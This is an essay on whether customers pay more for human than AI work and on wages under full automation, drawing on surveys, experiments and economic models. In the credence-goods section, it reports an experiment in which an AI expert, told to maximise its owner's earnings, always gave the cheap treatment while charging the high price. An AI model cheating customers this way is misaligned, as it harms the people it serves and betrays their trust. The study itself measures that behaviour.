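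## Do buyers choose people over machines?

Employers can redesign jobs so that beginners do work that needs judgment, but those jobs will last only if customers pay for the result. Most people say they prefer human-made work and human service. When researchers ask them to spend their own money, that preference often shrinks or disappears. It seems stronger for exclusive goods and where customers fear that a machine will cheat them. Sales would be better evidence than surveys or experiments, but companies that bring back human staff usually change several other things at once, so the effect of the staff is hard to isolate.

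### What people say

In *Struggle Premium* (2026), a study of attitudes to creative work, 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for work by a person than for an AI equivalent. CX Dive, a trade publication, describes a YouGov survey on customer service in which more than three quarters of consumers said that dealing only with a human "always" or "often" leads to better outcomes. In a survey by the technology company Ricoh, more than four in five respondents said they were more likely to stay loyal to companies that put human service first.

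People give these answers without having to pay for what they say they prefer, and some of the answers are about quality. Someone who expects a better outcome from a human may have used a lot of bad chatbots and might change her mind when they improve.

Researchers can isolate the preference for a human maker by showing everyone the same work and changing only the label. According to the literature review in *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people who believe a machine made a painting like it less and find it less beautiful and profound. Similar effects appear for music, for the credibility of news headlines, and for works that participants said they could not tell apart. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), people rated creative writing lower even when they believed the writer had only used AI for help. The researchers traced the lower ratings to how authentic the writing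 seemed, and several attempts to reduce the effect failed.

People often misjudge whether a human or an AI made a work of art. Columbia Business School describes a test with 28 images, half of them minor works by famous painters, including Gauguin and Warhol, and half AI imitations of their styles. Participants generally could not tell them apart, even when they felt sure they could. According to the full title of *Beauty Is Human*, when people love AI-generated art, "they think a human made it".

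Yunhao Zhang and a colleague at MIT Sloan found that when people knew who or what had made a piece of work, they rated human work higher but did not rate AI work lower. If this is right, sellers of human work could gain by advertising that a person made it, and sellers of AI work have less reason to fear disclosing that they used AI. But the disclosure study found a penalty for AI work, so researchers have not settled the question.

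### Choosing a doctor in Hong Kong

Medical care is a harder test because a mistake can do serious harm. In *Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Consultations*, a study for a November 2026 conference, Yim, Chung and colleagues asked 713 adults in Hong Kong to choose between imaginary consultations. The consultations differed in who conducted them and in diagnostic accuracy, waiting time, length, follow-up and cost.

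Choices like these reveal how much money people would trade for a human doctor. Suppose a patient picks a $150 consultation with a doctor over an otherwise identical $80 one with an AI, but switches when the AI costs $30. The doctor is worth between $70 and $120 extra to her. Yim and colleagues estimated such values statistically for the whole group:

$$\text{value of AI-only care} = \frac{\text{change in appeal from replacing the doctor with AI}}{\text{change in appeal from paying one dollar less}}$$

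The result was negative in every specialty, from about −$67 to −$158, and the aversion was stronger where the medical risk was higher. Respondents liked a human clinician alone best, a combination of AI and a human clinician second, and AI alone least.

Diagnostic accuracy influenced respondents' choices more than any other factor, so a sufficiently accurate AI could still win patients over. The estimate should already allow for accuracy, since the imaginary consultations listed it separately, but respondents may not have believed that an AI was as safe as a doctor with the same stated accuracy. Teaching people about AI may not reassure them, because the group that disliked AI care most also had the largest share of people with a good understanding of AI. The largest limitation is that nobody paid for anything or had an illness to treat.

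### Readers who had to pay

In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) compared what people say about AI writing with what they will give up for it. They recruited 654 Americans to read the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half of the readers believed Brown had written it, and the other half knew ChatGPT had.

The story broke off in the middle. Readers then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes they would spend typing out a text for it. A computer drew a price at random, and anyone who had offered at least that much paid the price drawn and got the ending. This method gives readers a reason to be honest, because offering less can make them miss the ending but can't lower the price. A reader who values the ending at 20 cents but offers 10 misses it whenever the price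 falls in between.

Readers rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower when they thought AI had written it, and marked it down most for authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. But the two groups' average offers differed by only 0.2 cents, or about 1%, and the time they were willing to spend typing differed by less than 2%. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

Afterwards, 36.6% of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Among them, those who thought they were reading AI's work rated it half a standard deviation lower than those who thought they were reading Brown's, but offered about as much for the ending.

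The study rules out a large premium better than a small one. Offers averaged about 18 cents, and readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more. If the lower rating had reduced offers at the same rate, the drop would have been

$$0.28 \times 4.8 \approx 1.3 \text{ cents}$$

or about 7%. Abel and Johnson's results imply a margin of error of roughly 2 cents, so they could have missed a difference of that size. People had also started the story already, and curiosity about the ending may have mattered more than its author. And they made their offers in private, whereas some people buy human-made things partly so that others will see them do it.

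### A market for computer games

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, built a market in which people competed directly with AI. In July 2026, 296 Americans each designed three simple computer games by sending instructions to an AI coding agent, starting from a plain black-and-white game. They could play each version and ask for changes three times. A language model also wrote a single set of instructions for the same coding agent, but it could not test or improve the game. The participants then became buyers and said how much they would pay to play someone else's game for at least a minute instead of the plain one. A random price again gave them a reason to answer honestly.

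Buyers offered an average of 47 cents for games that AI designed alone and 37 cents for games that people designed. Conlon and Schwardmann then recruited 180 game developers, graphic designers and content creators, and 549 new buyers who had not designed anything. Buyers rated the professionals' games above the amateurs' but still below the AI's, including for creativity. The professionals had expected to beat the AI by 17 cents a game and the amateurs by 9 cents, but they changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea.

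To test for a human premium, the researchers told only some buyers who had designed each game. Buyers who did not know paid 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human-designed ones, and buyers who did know paid 6.0 cents more. Knowing therefore reduced the gap by less than a cent, if at all. Telling some buyers that their money would go to the person who had designed the game did not change their offers.

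Buyers who had to guess the designer gave the AI's games a 59% chance of being made by a person and the human games a 58% chance, so buyers had not already worked out who designed each game.

However, the two labels in this experiment differ less than they seem to. Buyers saw either a game by a person "who worked with an AI" or one by AI alone, and AI wrote the code for both. Someone who cares about human craftsmanship might see little difference between them, especially since people also value writing less when AI helped with it. A one-minute game by an anonymous stranger is also a poor test of the loyalty readers may feel to a favorite novelist. Conlon and Schwardmann think their results apply more to mid-level creative jobs than to stars, and they acknowledge that a personal connection between maker and buyer might bring out a preference for human work that a label does not.

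### Bids for exclusive prints

The best experimental evidence for a human premium comes from work by Imas and Graelin Mandel. People bid on physical art prints that differed in how much AI had contributed and whether there was one copy or many. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made prints by 44% and of AI-made prints by 21%. Imas and Mandel conclude that people see anything AI has helped make as easy to reproduce, even when there is officially only one.

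These percentages measure the value of exclusivity, which is not the same as the human premium. Suppose a human-made print sells for $100 when there are many copies and an AI-made one for $120. As single copies they would sell for $144 and about $145, so the human artist would still earn slightly less. But whatever the starting prices, exclusivity raised the price of the human print relative to the AI print by the same proportion:

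$$\frac{1.44}{1.21} \approx 1.19$$

or 19%. Imas gives no number of bidders, so it is hard to say how precise the estimate is.

In an earlier experiment by Imas and Kristof Madarász, people would pay roughly twice as much for the same product after learning that a random group of others could not have it. The participants were anonymous, so they could not show it off. Imas takes this as evidence that people value having something others want and cannot get.

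Exclusivity probably matters less for most services than for an art print. A patient wants a nurse's attention, but she is unlikely to value it more because the patient in the next room has none. A customer who calls about a lost bank card has even less reason to care whether the help is exclusive. The finding is more relevant to bespoke tailors, private chefs and perhaps personal tutors, whose clients may partly be paying for something that other people don't have. Exclusivity also limits the number of these jobs, since a tutor whom every family could afford would no longer be exclusive.

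### When customers distrust the expert

Customers of mechanics, doctors and lawyers often cannot judge whether they needed the work they paid for. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, studied whether such customers prefer a human expert. In the experiments, each customer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and only the expert knows which. She gains 10 points if it is solved. A cheap treatment solves only small problems, while an expensive one solves both. The customer can agree to pay before she knows which treatment she will get, or stay away and keep 1.6 points. The points were worth real money.

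About 300 American customers chose among human experts, and about 600 others chose among AI experts based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Erlei instructed the model to earn as much as possible for its owner. He tried three versions, two of which had data from earlier rounds of the game. The table shows how many customers went to an expert at all.

| Rule | Human experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
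| None | 66% | 44–50% |
| Experts must solve the customer's problem | 78% | 77–78% |

Customers were right to be suspicious when there were no rules. The AI always gave the cheap treatment and charged the higher price, while only 15% to 20% of human experts chose to overcharge. One version of the AI charged 3 points for the cheap treatment and 5 for the expensive one. At those prices an honest expert would leave the customer with an average of

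$$\tfrac{1}{2}(10 - 5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(10 - 3) = 6$$

points, and an expert who always cheated would leave her with

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(10 - 5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 5) = 0.$$

A buyer could keep 1.6 points by staying away, so going was worthwhile only if she thought the chance of honesty was at least 1.6/6, or 27%. More people were willing to take that risk with a human than with a machine.

The gap disappeared once a rule required experts to solve the problem, which suggests that customers cared more about protection from cheating than about dealing with a person. The rule did not protect them from high prices, though. With two of the three AI versions, customers earned less than they did with human experts.

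In another experiment, human experts could leave their decisions to an AI and choose its goal. When customers could see that goal, AI experts instructed to maximize everyone's total earnings took business from human experts. So customers who distrust machines can come to trust them if they can find out a machine's goal and believe it. Real companies may find that goal harder to prove than an experimenter does.

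### Chatbots and high-status customers

Some customers dislike chatbot service even when it works. *Human Is Gold* (Tatavarthy, Martuza and Thorbjørnsen, 2026) reports three main experiments with American airline and bank customers, plus three supplementary studies, with more than 4,000 participants in total. Gold and platinum customers reacted worse to chatbot service than basic customers did, although the service achieved the same result.

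Tatavarthy and colleagues found two partial explanations. High-tier customers were more likely to feel that a chatbot ignored what was particular about them, and to feel entitled to a person. Their aversion to chatbots was also stronger when they had earned their status through effort or payment than when they had won it in a lottery, which fits the entitlement explanation well.

*Chatbots make even VIPs feel like “just another customer”* (Kragh, 2025) reports that a few words describing the chatbot as "personalized", "premium" or "highly rated" reduced the negative reaction by up to a third, though most of it remained. The experiments measured attitudes, so they don't show how many platinum customers would leave an airline over its chatbot.

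Several hotels and airlines already list round-the-clock human support as a perk for their best customers. This makes the basic service look worse and human service a clearer sign of status. In a 2026 Medallia survey reported by CX Dive, more than two thirds of consumers expected human service to become a premium feature while machines handle the rest. A company can offer this with a small team. For example, a bank with a million customers that promises human service to the top 2% needs only enough staff to serve 20,000 customers.

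### What businesses and their customers have done

Imas's main business example is Starbucks, which tried running its cafés with more automation and fewer workers, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas for each store. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that better seating, ceramic cups and staff's handwritten notes on cups had persuaded more customers to stay in the cafés.

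The reversal shows that a large company can lose something valuable by cutting staff. But customers may have valued the comfortable seats, or the shorter waits that came with more staff, rather than the human contact. Niccol's remarks do not separate these causes, and a better test would compare similar cafés that differed only in their staffing. The department store Nordstrom is also betting on human customer care, which is evidence of what its managers expect customers to want.

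Some brands of clothing, cookware and baby products now advertise that people made their content, according to PYMNTS's *When Everything Looks Like AI, Being Real Becomes the Advantage*. McDonald's in the Netherlands withdrew an AI-made Christmas advertisement after viewers objected, and Pinterest added controls that let users filter out AI images. Pinterest users had complained that recipe searches led them to AI images on ad-filled sites with no real recipe. Useless pages made by people might have annoyed them just as much.

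Elsewhere, customers have chosen machines. Many people moved from travel agents to booking websites and from cashiers to self-checkout, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. These choices show how readily people give up human service for other advantages, but they do not prove that customers dislike it, since the machine may be cheaper or quicker.

Many buyers never meet the person whose work they are buying. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes an online image market with more than 62,000 artists and other producers. Its customers include writers who want a picture for an article and businesses that need one for a pamphlet. These customers mostly need an image that suits the page, and few of their readers will ask who made it.

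Sometimes the person who receives the service isn't the buyer. Conlon and Schwardmann list job interviews and debt collection among the tasks that firms now give to AI. The employer or lender makes that choice, and an applicant who would rather talk to a person can do little except apply elsewhere.

Some people even prefer a machine for emotional reasons. In *AI in Debt Collection* (2026), participants thought human collectors were fairer and more empathetic, but contact with them also made participants feel more stigmatized. Participants trusted human and AI collectors about equally. Someone who is ashamed of a debt may therefore prefer to deal with a machine.

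*She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) draws on a survey of 204 people and interviews with 30 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, a companion chatbot. They liked the chatbots' warmth and personal replies, but also that they were always available and never lost patience. Some became deeply attached to a chatbot while denying that it had real human qualities. Heavy users may want different things from most people, but they show that some people can find comfort in a machine without believing that it feels anything.

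### Which reasons will survive better AI

Buyers who avoid machines because they expect worse results will have less reason to do so as the results improve. High stakes make this change larger, and can even reverse the preference. Ignoring convenience, the most a patient should pay extra for a doctor is roughly

$$(\text{AI's error rate} - \text{doctor's error rate}) \times \text{cost of an error} + \text{value of the human contact}$$

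Suppose an error would cost a patient $5,000 and she values contact with a doctor at $40. If the AI makes mistakes in 4% of cases and the doctor in 2%, she should pay up to $140 more for the doctor, because fewer errors save her $100 on average and the contact is worth $40. If the AI's error rate falls to 1%, the doctor's extra errors would cost her $50 on average, $10 more than the contact is worth, so she should choose the AI even at the same price. If an error would cost only $500, the doctor's extra errors would cost her $5 on average, and she would still prefer the doctor at the same price. The stronger aversion to AI in risky Hong Kong consultations, where it now protects doctors most, could therefore reverse if AI becomes more accurate than doctors.

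Patients may be slow to notice that AI has improved, as the game designers were until they saw its ideas. They may also want somebody to answer for a mistake, however rare mistakes become. Part of what they want is compensation, and Erlei's results suggest that making the provider liable can meet that need without a human expert. But some patients will also want a person to take moral responsibility for a decision about their life, even if they never need to blame anyone.

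If excellent machine service becomes cheap and common, human service may become a clearer sign of status. This would help people who serve wealthy or favored customers, but only as long as most customers don't get human service.

Emotional need can also protect jobs as AI improves when, as Susskind argues, the customer wants someone who shares her feelings. It protects them less where people mainly want patience, privacy or conversation at three in the morning, because machines can already provide those and are likely to get better at it.

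A preference for human-made things could last too, but buyers can act on it only if they know who made what. They can see that a live musician or a hairdresser is a person, but better AI makes it harder to tell whether a person produced a report, an illustration or a piece of software. Sellers will need labels that buyers trust, and dishonest rivals can easily copy those labels. Even an honest label may be hard to word, since most professionals will use AI for part of their work and some buyers value work less if AI was involved at all.

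## Would the work left to people be plentiful and well paid?

If machines became better than people at every task, including the ones that now protect experienced workers, people would still have some work. Some customers would insist on a person, and the owners of the machines could earn more by using them for other tasks. Economists disagree about whether people could live on the work left to them.

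### Why some work would remain

Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or clean 10 rooms in an hour, and a person can write 2 reports or clean 1 room. The machine is better at both, but it gives up 10 reports for each room it cleans, while the person gives up only 2. This gives her a comparative advantage in cleaning. If machine time is limited, the machine's owner does best to pay her to clean and keep the machine writing.

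In the early nineteenth century the economist David Ricardo used this reasoning to explain why a country that is worse at making everything can still gain from trade. His argument assumes that trading costs little. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Philip Trammell points out that a person could slow a process built for machines or lower the quality of the result. An owner might then choose not to employ her even if her hour of work would save some machine time.

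### The ceiling on pay

Comparative advantage explains who does which task but does not guarantee good pay. If the machine costs $50 an hour to run, each report costs $0.50. Nobody who is content with the machine's report will pay a person more than that for an equally good one, so someone who writes two an hour can earn at most $1. In general,

$$\text{highest hourly pay} = \frac{\text{person's output per hour}}{\text{machine's output per hour}} \times \text{machine's cost per hour}$$

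| Machine's cost per hour | Most a person can earn writing reports | Most a person can earn cleaning rooms |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| $50 | $1 | $5 |
| $1,000 | $20 | $100 |

Moving from writing to cleaning raises the wage ceiling fivefold, to $5 an hour, but few Americans could live on that. A cheaper machine would lower the ceiling for both jobs.

The last row shows what could happen if computing power were scarce. A machine's hourly cost includes what other users would pay for the chips it runs on, and AI is creating more uses for them. Patel says renting an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, costs more than it did three years ago, even though better chips now exist. But high prices encourage companies to make more chips, so scarcity may protect wages only for a while.

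Low pay in dollars need not mean poverty, because prices fall too. If the machine's cost falls from $50 an hour to $5 and the cleaner's pay falls from $5 to $0.50, her pay still buys ten reports. AI Frontiers uses a similar argument to suggest that living standards could rise even under full automation, as long as machines make most of what people buy.

Rent shows the limit of this argument. At $5 an hour, the cleaner has to work 180 hours to pay $900 in rent. At $0.50 she would have to work 1,800 hours, more than twice the number of hours in a month. Rents might fall as tenants became poorer, but they might not if the owners of machines wanted the same land for data centers or larger houses.

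Wages can go higher where customers prefer a person, by however much extra they will pay for one. Whether wages would be good under full automation therefore depends heavily on how many customers have this preference and how much they have to spend.

### Restrepo's model of full automation

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo builds the pay ceiling into a model of the whole economy. He assumes that enough computing power can do any kind of work and that the supply of computing power keeps growing.

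He separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. Energy, food production and science are probably bottlenecks, while crafts, hospitality and live performance are probably supplementary. In the model, machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, because any part left entirely to a fixed number of people would hold back growth. People may keep some of the supplementary work, but if their pay rose above the cost of the computing power needed to replace them, employers would automate that work too. People keep some jobs because so many of them can do the work that the pay is too low to make automation worthwhile.

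Total pay therefore has a limit, while income from computing power does not. Labor's share of national income can be no more than

$$\frac{\text{computing power needed to replace all workers}}{\text{computing power needed to replace all workers} + \text{computing power available}}$$

which falls toward zero as computing power grows.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ calculations a second and that all the world's computers could do about $10^{21}$. By that measure, the computers were equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Matching the brains of the roughly 170 million people in the US labor force would take 1,700 to 170,000 times as much computing power, which would be available in about 11 to 17 years if the supply doubled every year. The calculation is very rough, because the estimate of the world's computers dates from 2023 and a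 machine may need far fewer calculations than a brain to do an office job. But it suggests that scarce computing power could keep some wages up for years after AI was able to do the work.

Restrepo also finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. Otherwise, a group of them could do better by going back to producing everything without AI. In a competitive economy, their pay must therefore be at least what they could earn that way.

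This argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Workers who wanted to go back to farming the old way would need land, and AI companies might outbid them for it. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if such resources are limited, though he expects AI to help increase the supply of some of them. The result also concerns total pay, so some workers could lose a great deal while others gain.

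How suddenly workers lose pay depends on what is holding automation back. If computing power is scarce, companies automate a task only when it becomes cheap enough, and pay adjusts gradually. If computing power is plentiful but AI cannot yet do one task, people with that skill may earn unusually high wages until a new model can do it, and then their pay drops at once.

Restrepo doubts that customers' preference for a person will make much difference. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a machine could match the best therapists in the world, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour. This thought experiment shows how the preference could weaken, but not whether it will.

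### When wages rise and when they collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, look more closely at what happens to wages before full automation. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can do every task people can. They describe a race between automation, which crowds people into fewer tasks, and investment, which supplies more machines to support the tasks that people still do. In their model, people earn more than machines only while

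$$\text{share of tasks automated} < \frac{\text{capital}}{\text{capital} + \text{labor}}$$

An economy with ten units of capital (machines, buildings and computers) for each unit of labor reaches this point when machines can do about 91% of tasks. Wages start falling earlier, at about 83% of tasks in one example with that much capital, which is close to the 80% in Korinek's lecture. In that example, wages fall by about 85%.

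Korinek and Suh simulate four possible futures.

| Scenario | Speed of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never finish | Rise steadily, while output grows by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
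| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then begin to recover around the ninth year |

In the long run, wages can keep rising if there are always tasks that machines cannot do and if machines do not take over the rest faster than investment can keep up. With the numbers Korinek and Suh use, the limit is 18% of the remaining tasks a year, and wages grow fastest when machines take over 9% a year. These figures are not forecasts, because they assume that the stock of capital eventually grows by 18% a year, several times as fast as rich economies grow now. The limit would be lower in an economy that invested less.

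AI's recent progress has been faster than that limit on at least one test. The best AI system in October 2025 failed 97.5% of projects on the Remote Labor Index, and the best in November 2026 failed 58.7%, a fall of about 40%. But freelance projects on a test don't represent all the tasks in an economy, and employers have not automated everything AI can do. The comparison is a reason to worry about the speed of automation, but it doesn't show that wages are about to fall.

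Two extensions to the model have opposite effects on wages. If 10% of income goes to the owners of a resource in fixed supply, such as certain minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. If AI also automates research, faster technical progress can make wages grow again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to matter but do not model them together.

Governments could also forbid machines to do some work. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs, such as priest and judge, that society keeps for people even though machines could do them. Enough of these jobs would keep wages growing. In a simulation where a government limits automation to maximize wage growth, the economy loses little output at first but eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had. Without the limit, a country could use part of that output to support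 workers directly, so the limit makes most sense if the country cannot or will not redistribute income.

### Imas and Trammell on what people will buy

Imas expects customers' choices to preserve work for people, as a government limit on automation would. He thinks cheaper goods will shift spending toward human services, which by his count already employ nearly 50 million Americans.

Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, sets out the opposing case in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He first concedes that even a mild preference for people could raise the labor share. In his example, machine-made goods can give someone up to ten units of satisfaction and human services at most one more, so she could live well without human services. But each additional machine-made good adds less satisfaction. Once she has plenty of them, she would pay very little for more, while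 human services are still scarce.

The table applies his formula with human labor fixed at one unit. In the last column, companies invent new goods fast enough to keep up with the number of machines, so buyers never tire of what machines make.

| Machines | Labor's share of spending with the same goods | Labor's share of spending with new goods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 9% | 9% |
| 5 units | 52% | 2% |
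| 10 units | 99% | 1% |

Imas's prediction resembles the middle column and Trammell's the last one. Trammell imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who sees that people need only so many horses, yurts and cheeses, and who might predict that rising incomes would eventually go to singers. People did become far richer, but they spent the money on cars, phones and other things that no number of horses could replace. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6% of American national income.

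Trammell makes the same point with soda. Coca-Cola can limit how much Coke it makes, and many people are loyal to the drink. Yet the original Coke's share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today, because other companies kept inventing alternatives. He expects AI to invent alternatives to human services in the same way.

Human services also take up the customer's time. Someone might enjoy an evening at the theater but stay home for far better machine-made entertainment, even if the theater ticket were free. In that case, paying actors less would not bring the audience back, and actors' wages could fall to zero.

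Imas replies in the Patel interview that performers are the wrong comparison. He is thinking of jobs like a doctor's, where machines could do nearly everything but patients might still pay more for a person to deliver the diagnosis and support them. He also notes that very rich people today spend a lot on handmade clothes, art and personal attention.

In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell raises a strong objection to predicting spending from the habits of today's rich households, which is that they choose among today's goods. He argues that the budget of someone with 40 times the average income in medieval England would be a poor guide to what an ordinary American buys now.

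His history of singers is weaker evidence about jobs in general. People still listen to human singers all the time, but recordings let one singer serve millions of listeners, which a nurse cannot do. Trammell names nursing, teaching and haircuts as exceptions to the usual pattern. He thinks they have survived because machines could not match human minds and hands, while Imas thinks customers also value the person. Past spending cannot show who is right, because customers have rarely had a choice between a nurse and an equally good machine. In the experiments with real money, buyers' preference for human work was often too small to detect.

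The two economists also make different predictions. Trammell expects labor's share of income to approach zero in the long run but takes no position on whether wages will rise in absolute terms. Imas makes the narrower claim that human services will remain a substantial part of rich economies, which could be true even if labor's share falls. Both could be right for several decades. Imas adds that nobody has good data on how much more customers would pay to keep a person in each kind of job, so neither economist can estimate how long that period would last.

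### What Hubmer's data add

Both sides cite *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, Joachim Hubmer's 2023 study of why the share of American income that goes to workers was roughly stable until about 1980 and then declined. Hubmer traced the labor that goes into consumer goods and services through their whole supply chains and found that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on things that take a lot of labor to produce. Economic growth should therefore raise workers' share of income.

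But equipment also became cheaper, and firms used more of it in place of workers. According to Hubmer (2018), an earlier version of the paper, the price of equipment and software fell relative to consumer goods by about 3% a year before 1982 and about 6% a year afterwards. The shift in spending made up for this substitution until the early 1980s, but not after that.

The finding seems to conflict with Oberfield and Raval's result that manufacturers replace workers with machines only to a limited extent. The results differ partly because Hubmer counts the whole supply chain, including the work that firms buy from suppliers outside manufacturing. Hubmer estimates that cheaper machines lower workers' share of income.

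Imas concludes from this that spending can move toward labor-intensive services even while workers' share of all income falls. Trammell concludes that technology has already outweighed such a shift in spending once. He argues that within each of Hubmer's broad categories of goods, new products keep replacing old ones and are on average less labor-intensive.

Trammell's reading is better supported for labor's share as a whole, since that share fell as people became richer. But the fall itself is uncertain. Imas mentions a study by Atkinson that finds no decline when the accounting rules are held constant. Hubmer also did not test whether richer households want a person to serve them. They can buy products that take a lot of labor to make without caring who made them.

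### Moving into care and service jobs

Imas's 50 million jobs are already filled. Displaced office workers can join the people in those jobs only if they are able to do the work and there is enough money to pay everyone.

Imas answers the objection that not everyone can be an artist by arguing that a worker need only make customers feel that someone made the product for them. That is plausible for a café, but many jobs in the sector require more. An accountant who wants to become a nurse needs years of training and a license, and care work can be physically hard. Being good with clients may help, but no study cited here follows displaced office workers into care jobs, so it is unclear how many would do well.

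The history of telephone operators suggests that people displaced by AI are likely to end up in lower-paid work. In the Patel interview, Imas describes a study of how automatic switching replaced the operators between about 1920 and 1940. Most eventually found other jobs that paid less, but the change was too slow to become a national emergency. He worries that slow displacement by AI could be worse for workers politically than a sudden shock, because governments act quickly when unemployment jumps but may overlook people who move into worse-paid jobs one at a time.

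Displaced workers also need other work nearby. A national shortage of care workers does not help a paralegal whose town has no vacancies. English farm laborers rioted in 1830 after threshing machines took away their winter work, but according to AI Frontiers there were few or no riots in areas with more alternative work.

A large inflow would also affect people who already do these jobs. Their average pay is

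$$\frac{\text{total spending on their wages}}{\text{number of workers}}$$

If ten million displaced workers join the 50 million, total spending on wages has to rise by 20% just to keep average pay the same. If it rises by only 10%, average pay falls by about 8%, including for childcare workers and waiters whose own tasks AI hasn't affected. Licensing would partly protect nurses' pay, but only by keeping many of the newcomers out of nursing.

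In Korinek and Suh's model, pay could also become much more unequal. When workers differ in the most complex task they can do, a shrinking group at the top may earn more and more while everyone else's wages fall to the cost of using a machine instead. Pay for relational work could divide in a similar way, with a few famous chefs and tutors earning fortunes and many others competing for ordinary customers. Average pay would then be a poor guide to what most people earn.

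### Who would pay for human services

Workers can hire one another. A barber may pay for a music lesson, for example, and the music teacher may pay for a haircut. But workers also buy machine-made goods, and that money goes to the owners of the machines. Wages will stay up only if the owners spend some of it on human services.

Suppose that machines make all goods, that people provide all human services, and that all spending on those services goes to wages. If owners spend a share *c* of their income on human services and workers spend a share *h*, then

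$$\text{labor share} = \frac{c}{c + 1 - h}$$

| Owners spend on human services | Workers spend on human services | Labor share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | 3% |
| 10% | 40% | 14% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% |

The result depends mostly on what share of their income the owners spend on human services. If ownership were spread widely, the owners would be ordinary households and might spend 40%, as in the last row. If a few people owned nearly everything, they would probably spend a much smaller share, because one person can use only a limited number of tutors.

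Owners could also invest the money instead of spending it. Patel observes that Mark Zuckerberg keeps most of his wealth in Meta, where it pays for more data centers. Building a data center now employs people, but if machines could build it, the money would create almost no wages. Trammell adds that people who never tire of accumulating wealth save more, so over time they would own a growing share of everything. Imas replies that the very rich have usually spent or given away their fortunes eventually, often to win admiration, and that they will have less reason to invest if returns fall. Both agree that the economy is unlikely to shrink, since invested money still adds to output. But it could grow without employing many people.

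The interview compares several ways governments could give more people the money to buy human services. A negative income tax, which tops up low earnings, would work from the day it became law, but a later government could cut it. Giving everyone shares in companies would be harder to undo, but it would take years to produce much income and could fail if the government chose the wrong companies. Imas prefers ownership to a universal payment because he fears that people who can no longer earn a living and depend on a government check would be at the mercy of whoever is in power.

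Redistribution also depends on how much wealth AI creates. Trammell and Imas think that AI capable of replacing most office workers would make the economy much richer, so there would be enough to compensate those workers. If AI were only slightly cheaper than the people it replaced, it would displace workers without creating much new wealth. They consider this unlikely but possible.

### Countries without AI companies

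Imas thinks economists have neglected poorer countries. His argument about human services applies least well to them, because their exports often compete directly with machines. If AI solved customers' software problems for $0.50 each, a call-center agent in Manila who solved 2.5 an hour could earn at most $1.25 an hour. Lower living costs might let her accept that wage for longer than an American could, but they would not raise the maximum.

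Poorer countries also cannot easily sell care to rich customers abroad. A carer has to be in the same room as the patient, so either the carer has to migrate or the patient has to visit. Only some services, such as private lessons, work well by video. Customers at home have less money to spend on human services, and they would have even less if factories and call centers closed.

Trammell suggests that these countries invest in the AI economy now, perhaps through state investment funds. If AI makes returns very high, small savings could grow into much larger sums. At 30% a year, $1,000 would grow to about $13,800 in ten years, compared with about $1,600 at 5%. But the poorest countries have little to invest, and high returns are not certain.

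Whether this would work also depends on who gains most from AI. Imas compares electricity, which mainly enriched the people and businesses that used it, with social media, where much of the profit went to the platforms. If AI turns out like electricity, almost every successful company will benefit and a broad basket of shares will be enough. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make this outcome more likely. If a few companies keep most of the profit, an investor who doesn't own shares in them could gain little.

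Poorer countries could also gain from using AI themselves. Imas says mobile banking is much more common in Nigeria than in Germany, which suggests that countries can sometimes skip a stage of development. Trammell would put investment ahead of retraining because AI may advance too quickly for schools to keep up, though he would do both. If progress is slow, people who know how to use AI will be more productive. But Patel doubts that countries with weak schools can build good retraining programs.
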